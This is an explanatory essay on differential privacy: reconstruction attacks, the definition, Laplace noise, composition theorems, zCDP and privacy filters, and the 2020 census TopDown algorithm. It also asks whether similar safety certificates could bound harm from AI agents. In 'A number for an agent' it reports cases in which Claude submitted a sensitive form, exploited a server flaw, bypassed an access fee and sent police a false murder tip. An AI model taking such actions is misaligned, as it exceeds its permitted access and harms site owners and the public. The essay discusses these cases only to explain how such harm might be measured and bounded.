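# What made differential privacy deployable, and whether safety guarantees for AI agents could follow

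## What differential privacy promises, and what a guarantee for an AI agent would have to promise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the published results of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Four computer scientists set it out in 2006. Apple and Google later adopted it, as did the US Census Bureau for its 2020 census. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned it from census publications. Older safeguards, such as deleting names or merging small categories, rely on someone's judgement that a release looks harmless, whereas differential privacy provides a numerical limit and a proof that the computation stays within it.

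Researchers have since tried to put a comparable number on the harm that can come from AI agents, which are AI models that act through email, web browsers and file systems. How far they can succeed depends on what the privacy number guarantees and under what conditions.

### Totals are equations

Statistical agencies publish totals so as not to publish records. Enough exact totals, though, give the records back. Cynthia Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that six other researchers also signed, shows this with an invented county. It has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, and each town has one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the headcount of a single firm would break US law, so the agency publishes only sums over two firms:

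- A: both firms in North Bend
- B: both firms in South Bend
- C: the two breweries
- D: the two bottling companies
- E: the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler

For example, the totals might be A = 17, B = 29, C = 32 and E = 21. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and those of each South Bend firm once. Subtracting B leaves 24, which is twice the number at the North Bend brewery. So that brewery employs 12 people, the North Bend bottler 5, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 9. Total D adds no information because it always equals A + B − C, so nobody could have worked out the four numbers from A to D without E, the harmless-looking figure about ownership.

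Two published averages can reveal one person's salary. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) imagine a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone who knows the headcount can calculate that the new employee earns $630,000.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the general result in 2003. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and an attacker may ask roughly how many 1s there are in any group of them. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues summarise the result in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Unless the errors in the answers are at least of the order of √n, an attacker with realistic computing power and no limit on questions can rebuild the database almost exactly, with perhaps one entry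 in 10,000 wrong. For a million people, that means errors of about a thousand. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the errors must be a fixed fraction of n, which makes the answers useless. If users may ask far fewer than n questions, however, errors well below √n are enough. Any workable guarantee therefore has to account for everything an organisation has already released, and differential privacy does this with rules for how privacy losses add up.

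### The definition

Noise helps, then, but an agency still needs to know how much to add and what the noise buys. Dwork and her three co-authors answered by comparing two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. Such datasets are neighbours. In the 2006 paper one person's record replaces another's; Fioretto and colleagues mostly use the other common convention, in which one dataset has one person more. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

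Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ = 0, changing one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε, because the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The privacy loss for a particular output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under D and D′, and ε is the upper bound on that loss.

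The 2006 paper called this property ε-indistinguishability and had no δ. Adding a small δ allows slight violations of the ε limit, so its size must be chosen carefully. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's full record. They use it to show that an average measure of difference is inadequate, because the output distributions for neighbouring datasets differ by only 1/n even though every release exposes somebody. The ratio test rules out this procedure, because the published record may be possible under one dataset and impossible under the other. Setting δ = 1/n would allow the procedure again, so practitioners set δ far below 1/n.

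### One count, with noise

Suppose 412 people in a town have a medical condition and a health agency wants to publish the count. The sensitivity of a query is the most that one person's data can change its exact answer. For a count, it is 1.

The agency draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, and adds it to 412. The distribution's scale, which sets its width, is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, and the probability density of a noise value y is ¼ × e^(−|y|/2). The error averages 2 people in size and stays below 2 × ln 20, or about 6, in 95 per cent of draws.

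The ratio holds for every output because removing one patient changes the distance between the true count and the published value by at most 1, and each extra unit of distance divides the noise's density by e^0.5. Suppose the agency publishes 415. If the true count is 412, the noise was 3, with density proportional to e^(−1.5). Without one of the patients, the true count would be 411 and the noise 4, with density proportional to e^(−2). The first density is e^0.5 times the second, which is exactly the permitted factor.

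This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the town. A count over a whole country needs the same two-person error, so the error matters much less for large populations than for small ones. Averages do even better. Fioretto and colleagues work out the mean age of 10,000 people, where one person can shift the answer by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. At ε = 0.5, the published mean is within about 0.06 years of the truth 95 per cent of the time. These calculations require a known cap on how much one person can change the answer. A sum of incomes has no natural cap, so whoever runs the query has to impose one before adding noise.

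### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure used to publish a statistic. If the random noise happens to be zero and the agency publishes the exact count, the guarantee still holds. The claim is hard to check from outside because nobody can tell from the figure 415 whether the procedure that produced it was differentially private.

The guarantee also holds no matter what the attacker already knows, a test that earlier methods failed badly. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records without names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20, as Fioretto and colleagues recount. Six people in the city had the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in the right postal district. Sweeney could therefore pick out the governor's medical records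 by using a list the agency had not considered. With differential privacy, nobody has to guess which other lists exist. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, has unlimited computing power and holds every record except the target's.

What such an attacker can still learn has an exact limit. The privacy blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, starts from a suspicion that the target is in the data and asks how far one output can move it. By Bayes' rule the odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. That gives these ceilings:

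| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 10% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 99% |

A procedure with ε = 5 satisfies the definition as fully as one with ε = 0.1, but in the worst case it protects hardly anything, as the last row shows.

Two further properties made the definition practical. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. An agency can therefore safely round 415.3 to 415 or change a count of minus two to zero. The proof is that any final result corresponds to some set of raw outputs that lead to it, and the inequality already covers every set of raw outputs.

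The other concerns groups. If two datasets differ in k people, the first can be turned into the second by changing one person at a time. Each change multiplies the bound by e^ε, so the total factor is at most e^(kε). Protection therefore weakens at a known rate as the group grows. For a household of five at ε = 0.5, the factor is at most about 12, which is much weaker protection than a single member gets.

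### Who adds the noise

In the examples so far, a curator holds the raw data and adds the noise before release. Everyone in the data has to trust the curator, because differential privacy doesn't protect them if the curator leaks the raw data or someone steals it. Preventing that is a separate problem of security. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that protecting privacy when publishing statistics remains difficult even with perfect control over access to the data.

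The alternative is the local model, in which each person's device adds noise before sending any data. It descends from randomized response, a survey technique Warner proposed in 1965. Ted's version asks people whether they have used illegal drugs in the past week. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth; on tails they flip again and answer Yes for heads and No for tails. A drug user then answers Yes with probability 75 per cent and anyone else with probability 25 per cent, a ratio of 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate how many people used drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people answer Yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who told the truth, so an estimated 30 per cent used drugs.

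The coin flips make the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 respondents, they alone give the estimated number of drug users a standard deviation of about 27, whereas a curator who held the true answers could offer the same ε with a standard deviation of about 1.3. With a million respondents, the standard deviation from the coin flips grows to roughly 870, while the curator's stays at 1.3. Removing the need for a trusted curator therefore takes a great deal of data, which mostly very large organisations have.

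### What it leaves out

Differential privacy does not protect people from every harm that a published statistic can cause. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate this limit with Rick, a smoker who joins a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer, who knows that he smokes, raises his premium. Differential privacy neither prevents this harm nor counts it as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

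The definition limits only the difference that Rick's participation makes. One can object that this leaves out a harm, since his premium still went up. But any true fact about a population tells an observer something about its members, so a ban on learning anything about Rick would ban the study. It would also defeat the purpose of such databases, which *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* describes as learning about the population while protecting the individuals in it. The definition promises less than most people would expect from the word "privacy", and that is a large part of why anyone can keep the promise.

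### A number for an agent

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by choosing actions and seeing their results. Each action is a tool call, a request to outside software to do something such as open a message, run a search, or delete a file. An episode is one complete run on one task. An agent clearing an inbox might make forty tool calls in an episode, and what it reads in one call affects what it does in the next.

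Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) listed cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or bypassed a token or fee to reach data. Some of these cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, though Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

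Cutting access allows the agent no live web actions. An operator who wants the agent to keep working needs a limit above zero and a reason to believe that limit will hold. A safety certificate gives an upper limit on the probability or amount of a defined harm, along with the confidence and assumptions under which the limit holds. For example, a certificate might read, "With 95 per cent confidence, at most one episode in 1,000 sends a customer's data outside the company, provided that the tasks resemble those in the test and nobody changes the model."

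Every part of that sentence is necessary. The harm has to be something an observer can recognise. Software can count submitted forms, but Anthropic's category is forms that Claude should not have submitted, and identifying those takes judgement about the site and the task. The limit needs a unit, because a risk of one in a thousand per tool call could be as high as one in twenty-five for an episode of forty calls. The guarantee needs a confidence level wherever the evidence is a sample of test runs, since a bad agent can look good by chance. The assumptions matter most when they fail, for instance when a stranger plants instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

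A guarantee is harder to give for an agent than for a noisy count. The designer of the Laplace procedure chose the distribution of the noise and so knows it exactly for every possible dataset. An agent's distribution over actions comes out of training, and observers can only sample it. Sensitivity, the cap on how much a single record can change the count, also has no obvious counterpart for agents, since a single tool call might delete a company's backups. Finally, a limit on the probability of a bad event resembles δ more than ε, and people who use differential privacy keep δ vanishingly small because they do not want to rely on it.

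Six questions bring out how much any such number is worth. For differential privacy the answers are fairly clear.

- What does it limit? The change that one person's data can make to the distribution of outputs.
- Against whom does it hold? Anyone who sees the output, whatever they know already. In the curator model it gives no protection from the curator.
- Who enforces it? The curator, or the software on each person's device.
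- Does it add up over many uses? Yes. In the simplest case the ε values of separate releases add.
- Who sets the number? Some person or institution has to. Dwork and colleagues described ε in 2006 as "a parameter chosen by policy", and nothing in the mathematics picks a value.
- How can an outsider check the claim? A proof covers the design. The published figures show very little, so an outsider has to examine the code that produced them or run it many times.

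## Composition theorems: how privacy losses add up

The ε of a single count is a poor guide to the total privacy loss when an agency queries a dataset a hundred times. Older anonymisation rules had no way to account for losses across several releases. The best known, k-anonymity, requires every record in a published table to match at least k − 1 others on age, postcode and similar details. Suppose two hospitals each publish a table that meets the rule with k = 3, and both have treated the same woman for the same illness. In the first table, the three patients with her age and postcode have flu, cancer and diabetes. In the second, the matching three have cancer, asthma and a broken wrist. Anyone who knows her age and postcode, and that she went to both hospitals, can work out that she has cancer. Neither hospital could have found this problem by studying only its own table.

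Exact counts fail in the same way as the two average salaries. In *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, Steinke and Ullman (2020) imagine a health insurer that tells an employer that 416 staff have claimed for a certain condition and the next day, after a recruit has started, that 417 have. Each figure looks harmless alone, but together they reveal that the recruit has the condition.

With noise, the insurer might publish 420 one day and 415 the next, which hides the difference of one. But the protection weakens as the insurer answers more questions. If each answer carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 14, an employer who asks the same question 10,000 times and averages the answers gets the true count to within a fraction of a person. The insurer could prevent this by repeating its first answer, but Dinur and Nissim's attack works with questions that are all different. Composition theorems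 account for this cumulative loss by deriving the guarantee for many uses together from the guarantees for each.

### Basic composition

The simplest theorem says that the ε values add, and its proof takes a few lines. Suppose an agency runs two procedures on the same data with independent noise and publishes both outputs. The first procedure is differentially private with ε₁ and the second with ε₂. Take any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any pair of outputs y₁ and y₂. Since the noise is independent, the probability of the pair is the product of the two separate probabilities, so

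Pr[y₁, y₂ | D] / Pr[y₁, y₂ | D′] = (Pr[y₁ | D] / Pr[y₁ | D′]) × (Pr[y₂ | D] / Pr[y₂ | D′]) ≤ e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Summing over all the pairs in a set extends the limit to that set, and repeating the argument extends it to any number of procedures. The proof also holds if an analyst chooses the second query after seeing y₁. The second ratio then depends on y₁ but never exceeds e^ε₂. If the procedures have δ allowances, those also add up.

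Suppose an agency answers 100 counting queries at ε = 0.1 each. Each answer has Laplace noise of scale 10, so it is off by 10 people on average. By basic composition, the total ε is 10. That allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, which in the worst case is no meaningful protection. To reduce the total to ε = 1, the agency would have to answer each query at ε = 0.01, which would raise the average error to 100 people.

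Because privacy losses add up, an organisation can set a total and divide it up. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that composition lets policymakers treat privacy loss as a resource with a budget. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, compares it to a budget of money. Giving one table more of the budget makes that table more accurate but leaves less for the others, so somebody has to judge which statistics matter most.

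No composition rule can give a smaller total than simple addition if the limit has to hold for every possible output. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise. If a person's record adds one to all 100 counts and every published figure lands above the true count, each figure changes the odds by a factor of exactly e^0.1, and together they change the odds by a factor of e^10. This requires all 100 noise values to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100, or less than one in 10^30. Under basic composition, the agency's privacy budget has to cover this outcome even though it will almost certainly never occur.

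### Advanced composition and the square root

In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan worked out what the agency saves by leaving such outputs out of the limit. Their advanced composition theorem, as Dwork (2022) states it in *Differential privacy*, covers k uses of procedures that each satisfy the definition with ε and δ. For any extra allowance δ′ above zero, the whole sequence satisfies it with a total δ of kδ + δ′ and

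ε_total = ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

For the 100 queries, with δ = 0 and δ′ set to one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05. The total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

The square root appears because privacy loss is random and can be positive or negative. It is positive when the output fits the real dataset better than the neighbouring one, and negative when the noise makes the output fit the neighbour better, which misleads the attacker. Over many queries, the positive and negative losses partly cancel.

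Randomized response shows most clearly how privacy losses add up. At ε = 0.1, a respondent with a yes-or-no secret tells the truth 52.5 per cent of the time and lies 47.5 per cent of the time. A true answer has a privacy loss of +0.1 and a false one −0.1, so the average loss is only 0.005. After 100 such answers, the total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent steps grows with the square root of their number. Totals above 2.5 are unusual, and a total of 10 would need 100 true answers in a row. This analysis also applies to more complicated procedures. Steinke proves that an attacker comparing two neighbouring datasets learns no more from any ε-differentially private procedure than from randomized response with the same ε, since post-processing the randomized response reproduces the procedure's output.

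The mean loss has to be small for any such procedure. Probabilities add up to 1 under both datasets, so outputs can't all be more probable under D than under D′. The mean loss therefore can't reach ε, which would require every output to be e^ε times as probable under D. It is at most ε²/2 per query, while the standard deviation can be as large as ε. At ε = 0.1, the first limit is 20 times smaller than the second, so fluctuations account for most of the privacy loss.

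The 2010 formula contains both parts. The first term is a safety margin of √(2 ln(1/δ′)) standard deviations, which is about 5.3 when δ′ is one in a million. One standard deviation is ε√k. The second term is the mean, which grows in proportion to k. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's proof set the mean about twice as high as necessary, and later work halved it.

The theorem does not always improve on plain addition. For ten queries at ε = 0.1, it bounds the total loss at about 1.8, while addition gives 1.0. At that ε, the theorem gives the lower bound only from around 35 queries. For 100 queries at ε = 1, it gives 224 against 100, because the mean loss per query is no longer small. Both bounds are valid, so an agency can use the lower one. The saving also depends on positive and negative losses cancelling out, which can't happen in a count of an AI agent's harmful actions because each action can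 only add to the total.

### Better bookkeeping

The advanced theorem reduces each query to a pair of numbers, ε and δ, before adding anything up. That throws away information about how the privacy loss is distributed. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, keeps more of it. Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke proposed it in 2016, building on an earlier version by Dwork and Rothblum, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A procedure satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0, the privacy loss Z obeys

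E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ)

The two sides are equal for a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the definition requires that large losses be no more likely than under that distribution.

The accounting is then simple. A procedure that is differentially private with ε satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so each of the 100 queries costs 0.005. The ρ values add, which gives 0.5. To turn the total back into the usual terms, the agency chooses a δ and calculates

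ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At one in a million, this comes to 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8. The whole improvement on 6.3 comes from the mean, which is 0.5 here and was 1.05 in the 2010 formula. Steinke also proves a sharper conversion, which brings the total down to about 5.2.

| Accounting method | Total ε for 100 queries at ε = 0.1 | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 0 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 | 6.3 | one in a million |
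| zCDP, simple conversion | 5.8 | one in a million |
| zCDP, sharper conversion | 5.2 | one in a million |

Even an ε of 5.2 is a weak guarantee. The improvement is easier to see when an agency chooses a total privacy loss first and then calculates the noise it needs. Suppose it wants ε = 1 at δ = one in a million. For 100 queries, basic composition requires an average error of 100 people per answer, and zCDP requires about 54. For 10,000 queries, the errors are 10,000 people and about 535. In a city of 100,000, an error of 10,000 would ruin most counts, while an error of 535 would leave many of them usable.

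The gain is largest for Gaussian noise. It cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0, because the ratio of the two bell curves grows without limit far out in the tails. But its privacy loss follows the kind of bell curve that zCDP describes, with ρ equal to the squared sensitivity divided by twice the variance of the noise. Suppose the agency replaces the Laplace noise in its 100 answers with Gaussian noise of the same variance, which leaves the mean squared error unchanged. Each query then has ρ = 0.0025, half the previous value. The total ε is about 4.0 by the simple conversion and 3.3 by the exact formula for Gaussian noise.

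The zCDP definition also closes the loophole that δ creates. Dwork points out that an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. It does not satisfy zCDP for any ρ, because publishing the dataset has infinite privacy loss.

Ilya Mironov's Rényi differential privacy, from 2017, is more flexible. It measures the distance between the output distributions P and Q for neighbouring datasets by their Rényi divergence of order α,

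D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs with a large loss. zCDP requires D_α to be at most ρα at every order above 1, whereas Mironov's definition limits it at one chosen order, so it also covers procedures for which D_α is bounded only up to a certain order. For a sequence of queries, the limits at each order add up, so an organisation can keep running totals at several orders and, at the end, convert the one that gives the lowest ε.

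If all the queries have the same ε and δ, a formula gives their exact combined privacy loss. Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan proved that if the queries differ in these values, the calculation is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem such as a large logic puzzle. A fast exact method is unlikely to exist, so organisations use upper bounds and numerical approximations.

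### When the next query depends on the last answer

Analysts rarely choose all their questions in advance; they look at one result and then decide what to ask next. In many algorithms, each step also depends on earlier results. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a machine-learning model, repeatedly uses the data to compute a small correction to the model, applies it, and computes the next correction from the updated model.

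Privacy definitions that protect only typical datasets can fail when algorithms are combined. Steinke and Ullman show this with two algorithms and a dataset of n secret bits, one per person, which look like coin flips to an outsider. For n = 10,000, the first algorithm takes a guess at the bits as input and returns the entire dataset if the guess matches in at least 52.5 per cent of places, and nothing otherwise. A blind guess matches about 50 per cent and has a chance of roughly three in ten million of reaching the threshold, so this algorithm is very private by an average-case standard. The second algorithm, randomized response, publishes a noisy copy that matches the data in about 55 per cent of places, and it is also private on its own. But an attacker who submits the noisy copy as the guess will almost certainly receive the entire dataset, because the bits no longer look random to someone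 who has seen that copy.

Basic and advanced composition both allow each query to depend on earlier answers, because differential privacy holds for every dataset, including those that remain plausible after those answers. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the theorems still require the number of queries and the ε of each to be fixed at the start, a condition most people had overlooked. An analyst who keeps asking until some noisy answer passes a threshold breaks this condition, because nobody can know beforehand how many queries that will take.

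Rogers and colleagues proved that waiting until the analyst has finished and then putting the actual ε values into the formula works for basic composition but can fail for advanced composition. Under the advanced theorem, the loss after exactly 100 queries is very unlikely to be above the limit. But an attacker trying to tell two datasets apart can calculate the running loss from the answers and stop when it peaks. The running loss behaves like a random walk, which is far more likely to cross a limit at some point than to be above it at a time fixed in advance.

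Rogers and colleagues proposed two meters to deal with this. A privacy filter starts with a budget and, before each query, either continues or halts so that the whole interaction stays within the budget. A privacy odometer has no budget. After each query it reports an upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability all of these limits hold at once. An odometer is harder to design because its limits must hold wherever the analyst chooses to stop. Rogers and colleagues proved that it must therefore sometimes report a higher figure than advanced composition would give for a fixed number of queries. Their odometer's figure is higher by a factor of at most √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million records. The difference disappears when δ is far below 1/n, as it usually is.

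Their filter had no such penalty in principle, but its constants were too large for practical use. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that obstacle. For queries with δ = 0, their filter lets the analyst continue as long as the next query would keep

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½ Σε²

within the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squares of the ε values spent. This is the 5.8 calculation again, now with no need to fix anything but the budget. The 100 queries at 0.1 use up a sum of squares of exactly 1. An analyst who has asked 50 of them has 0.5 left, and could spend it on 200 more queries at 0.05 or on a single precise one at about 0.7.

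Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that full adaptivity requires essentially no extra privacy budget. That is true for their filter, but two papers show that it doesn't extend to the most exact forms of accounting. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) proves that what it calls the natural filter can let an analyst exceed the budget, even when every query has δ = 0. This filter tracks the whole privacy loss distribution and halts when it reaches the limit. Tracking the whole distribution could save budget, because a single number such as ρ leaves out part of it. But the filter is reliable only when combining permitted queries always gives another permitted query and any two of them can be ranked by how private they are. Two whole distributions, unlike two numbers, can't always be ranked, since one can be safer against common outputs and the other against rare ones. *f-Differential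 Privacy Filters* (2026) finds the same failure in a framework that describes privacy by an attacker's trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. The paper calls accounting based on Rényi differential privacy the current state of the art, because its filters are simple and tight.

### Four axioms that lead to the same definition

Differential privacy protects people even from an attacker who knows every record but one. Few real attackers know that much, and several researchers have proposed weaker definitions in the hope of adding less noise. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025; published at ITCS 2026) proved that no weaker definition satisfying four conditions can be fundamentally different from differential privacy and still compose well.

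The paper considers any measure that gives each algorithm a single score, where zero is perfectly private and anything up to 1 counts as private. It shows that each axiom is necessary by describing a measure that satisfies the other axioms but scores something absurd as private. The first axiom has two parts, which the table lists separately.

| Axiom | What it requires | What passes as private without it |
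|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing: order | Reordering the records first does not worsen the score | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Preprocessing: values | Replacing each value by another, under a fixed rule, does not worsen the score | Publishing the whole dataset whenever one value makes up at least 60 per cent of it |
| No blatant non-privacy | An algorithm whose output lets someone reconstruct about 90 per cent of a hard-to-guess dataset is not private | Every algorithm |
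| Strong composition | The combined score of ℓ algorithms grows more slowly than ℓ, roughly as ℓ^c with c below 1 | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Linear scalability | With k times as much data, an algorithm can do the same job at about 1/k of the score | Publishing the first half of the dataset |

The last two axioms work together. Without linear scalability, someone could take a measure whose scores add up over repeated uses and replace each score with its square root. The new scores would grow with the square root of the number of uses, but nobody would be any safer.

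The proof starts with an algorithm whose output depends noticeably on which sample it receives. Running it repeatedly, each time with a fresh random relabelling of the possible values, reveals roughly one bit of information about the sample per run. A number of runs not much larger than the sample is enough to reconstruct nearly all of it, so the combination is blatantly non-private. By strong composition, at least one run must have had a substantial score, and by the preprocessing axiom the original algorithm's score was at least as high. An algorithm with a low enough score must therefore have output that is stable from one sample to another, and earlier work had shown how to convert stable algorithms into differentially private ones.

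In this theorem, "equivalent to differential privacy" means that for each algorithm with a good score, there is a differentially private one that solves the same statistical tasks with about the same chance of failure, though it may need more data. The original algorithm may not be differentially private itself. With the best known form of composition, an algorithm that uses n records has a private counterpart that uses about n². Ignoring constants, a study of 1,000 people might need a million. The counterpart may also take impractically long to run, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether an efficient version exists. The theorem is about learning the properties of a population from independent samples, so it doesn't cover a census table, which has to be accurate about the particular people counted.

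A weaker definition could therefore still save a great deal of data or computing time. The theorem rules out a definition that composes well and allows a statistical task that is impossible under differential privacy with any feasible increase in sample size. It also applies only to the version with a δ. With δ = 0, privacy losses simply add, as the Laplace example showed, and the strong composition axiom fails.

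### How much of the success is due to composition

Dwork calls the ability to reason about cumulative loss the key to the success of differential privacy. Steinke and Ullman doubt that the field would have taken off without composition. All three helped develop the theory, and neither piece compares the adoption of differential privacy with that of a rival, so these claims are expert opinion.

The technical case is still strong. A designer training a model privately can prove the guarantee for one noisy step of gradient descent, then use the composition theorem to bound the total privacy loss over thousands of steps. Without such a theorem, which the two hospitals and the health insurer lacked, every new algorithm would need its own proof from scratch, and designers would have to check again after every release whether the earlier ones were still safe.

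Privacy losses can also be added up under other definitions. Blanc and colleagues note that this is true of some average-case definitions, and of the measure under which publishing half the dataset is acceptable. Differential privacy is unusual because its total grows slowly, stays valid when an analyst adapts to earlier answers, and limits something people care about. The first two properties come from composition, and the third comes from comparing neighbouring datasets in the worst case.

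Companies also had a reason to use differential privacy that has little to do with composition. According to Dwork, randomized response made up most of the industrial use of differential privacy as of 2022. It appealed to companies because a break-in at the server would not expose customers' true answers.

Composition theorems also don't cap the total privacy loss across organisations. Steinke points out that the theorem holds even when organisations don't coordinate. If two agencies each publish statistics about the same people at ε = 1, the combined ε is at most 2, even if neither agency has heard of the other. But nobody chose 2 as the limit, and a privacy budget restrains only the organisation that adopted it, so a third agency publishing at ε = 1 would raise the bound to 3.

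## The 2020 US census: how a privacy budget was set, spent and then banned

The US Census Bureau had a legal reason to want a provable limit on what its tables reveal. Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's answers, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. The Bureau must also publish a great deal, because states draw voting districts from its counts and the federal government uses them to distribute at least $675 billion a year, according to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* by Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022).

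From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere before adding up the tables. It kept the details secret because anyone who knew them could partly undo the protection. So nobody outside the Bureau could work out how much error the swaps had introduced or how well they protected people.

### Rebuilding the 2010 records

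Bureau researchers tested this protection by attacking their own tables. The 2010 census had produced more than 150 billion statistics, and the researchers used about 6 billion of them. Most of these described census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau reports on, which in a city are often a single city block. The researchers treated the tables as equations, as with the brewery totals, and had software search for lists of people that satisfied all of them. This produced a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted. They then attached names by looking up the block, sex and age in commercial databases, and compared the named records with the confidential ones.

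John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a court declaration in 2021. Forty-six per cent of the reconstructed records matched a real one on all five characteristics, or 71 per cent if the age could be a year out. The commercial data supplied names for 138 million records, and the names were correct for 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. An attacker with name and address lists as good as the Bureau's own would have correctly identified 179 million.

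Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. Their paper, *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), estimates how many matches guessing would produce. Women aged 37 make up about 0.65 per cent of the US population, so guessing "woman, 37" without using any census tables would match someone in about 48 per cent of 100-person blocks (1 − 0.9935^100). When Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks at random, about 53 per cent of the invented people matched somebody on age and sex. After they gave each invented person the most common race and ethnicity on the block, about 41 per cent matched on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46 per cent.

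Abowd and 13 co-authors replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They focused on people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block, because this kind of guessing always gets them wrong. They showed that an attacker using only 34 published tables could verify that every record was correct in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, because only one list of residents, with ages grouped into 38 bands, fitted the tables. In those blocks, the attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group with 95 per cent accuracy.

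The critics were right that the 46 per cent figure showed little without a baseline. The reply supplies one, and chance can't explain the result. Title 13 makes no exception for harmless answers, so it applies even if learning a neighbour's race does little harm.

### From noisy counts to a consistent census

The Bureau was unusually well placed to use differential privacy. It held all the raw data, so it could act as the single curator, and it could list the tables it meant to publish before releasing any. For most of the 2020 tables it used the TopDown algorithm, which adds noise to counts and then turns the noisy counts into a consistent set of records.

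The algorithm starts from the edited census file, which it treats as a table of counts. For the redistricting files, which states use to draw voting districts, each person belongs to one of 2,016 types, defined by eight kinds of living arrangement, two age groups (adults and children), two ethnicities (Hispanic or not) and 63 combinations of race. The table has a cell for each type in each of 5.9 million blocks, about 11.9 billion cells in total. The country had about 331 million people, so at least 97 per cent of the cells are zero.

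From these cells the algorithm calculates groups of counts, such as the number of people in each racial category. It does this for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, and adds whole-number noise to each count from a version of the Gaussian distribution. Changing one person's record can remove one person from one count in a group and add one to another, so the group's sensitivity is √(1² + 1²) = √2. In zCDP, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ then gives each group a cost of

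ρ = 2 / (2σ²) = 1/σ²

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 people therefore gives ρ = 0.01, and a standard deviation of 5 gives ρ = 0.04. Every resident lives in one block, one tract, one county and so on, so the values of ρ at all the levels add up. Abowd and colleagues give the total for the redistricting files as ρ = 2.63. Dividing that evenly among 60 groups of counts would mean noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 people. The Bureau did not divide it evenly, because some counts mattered more to users than others.

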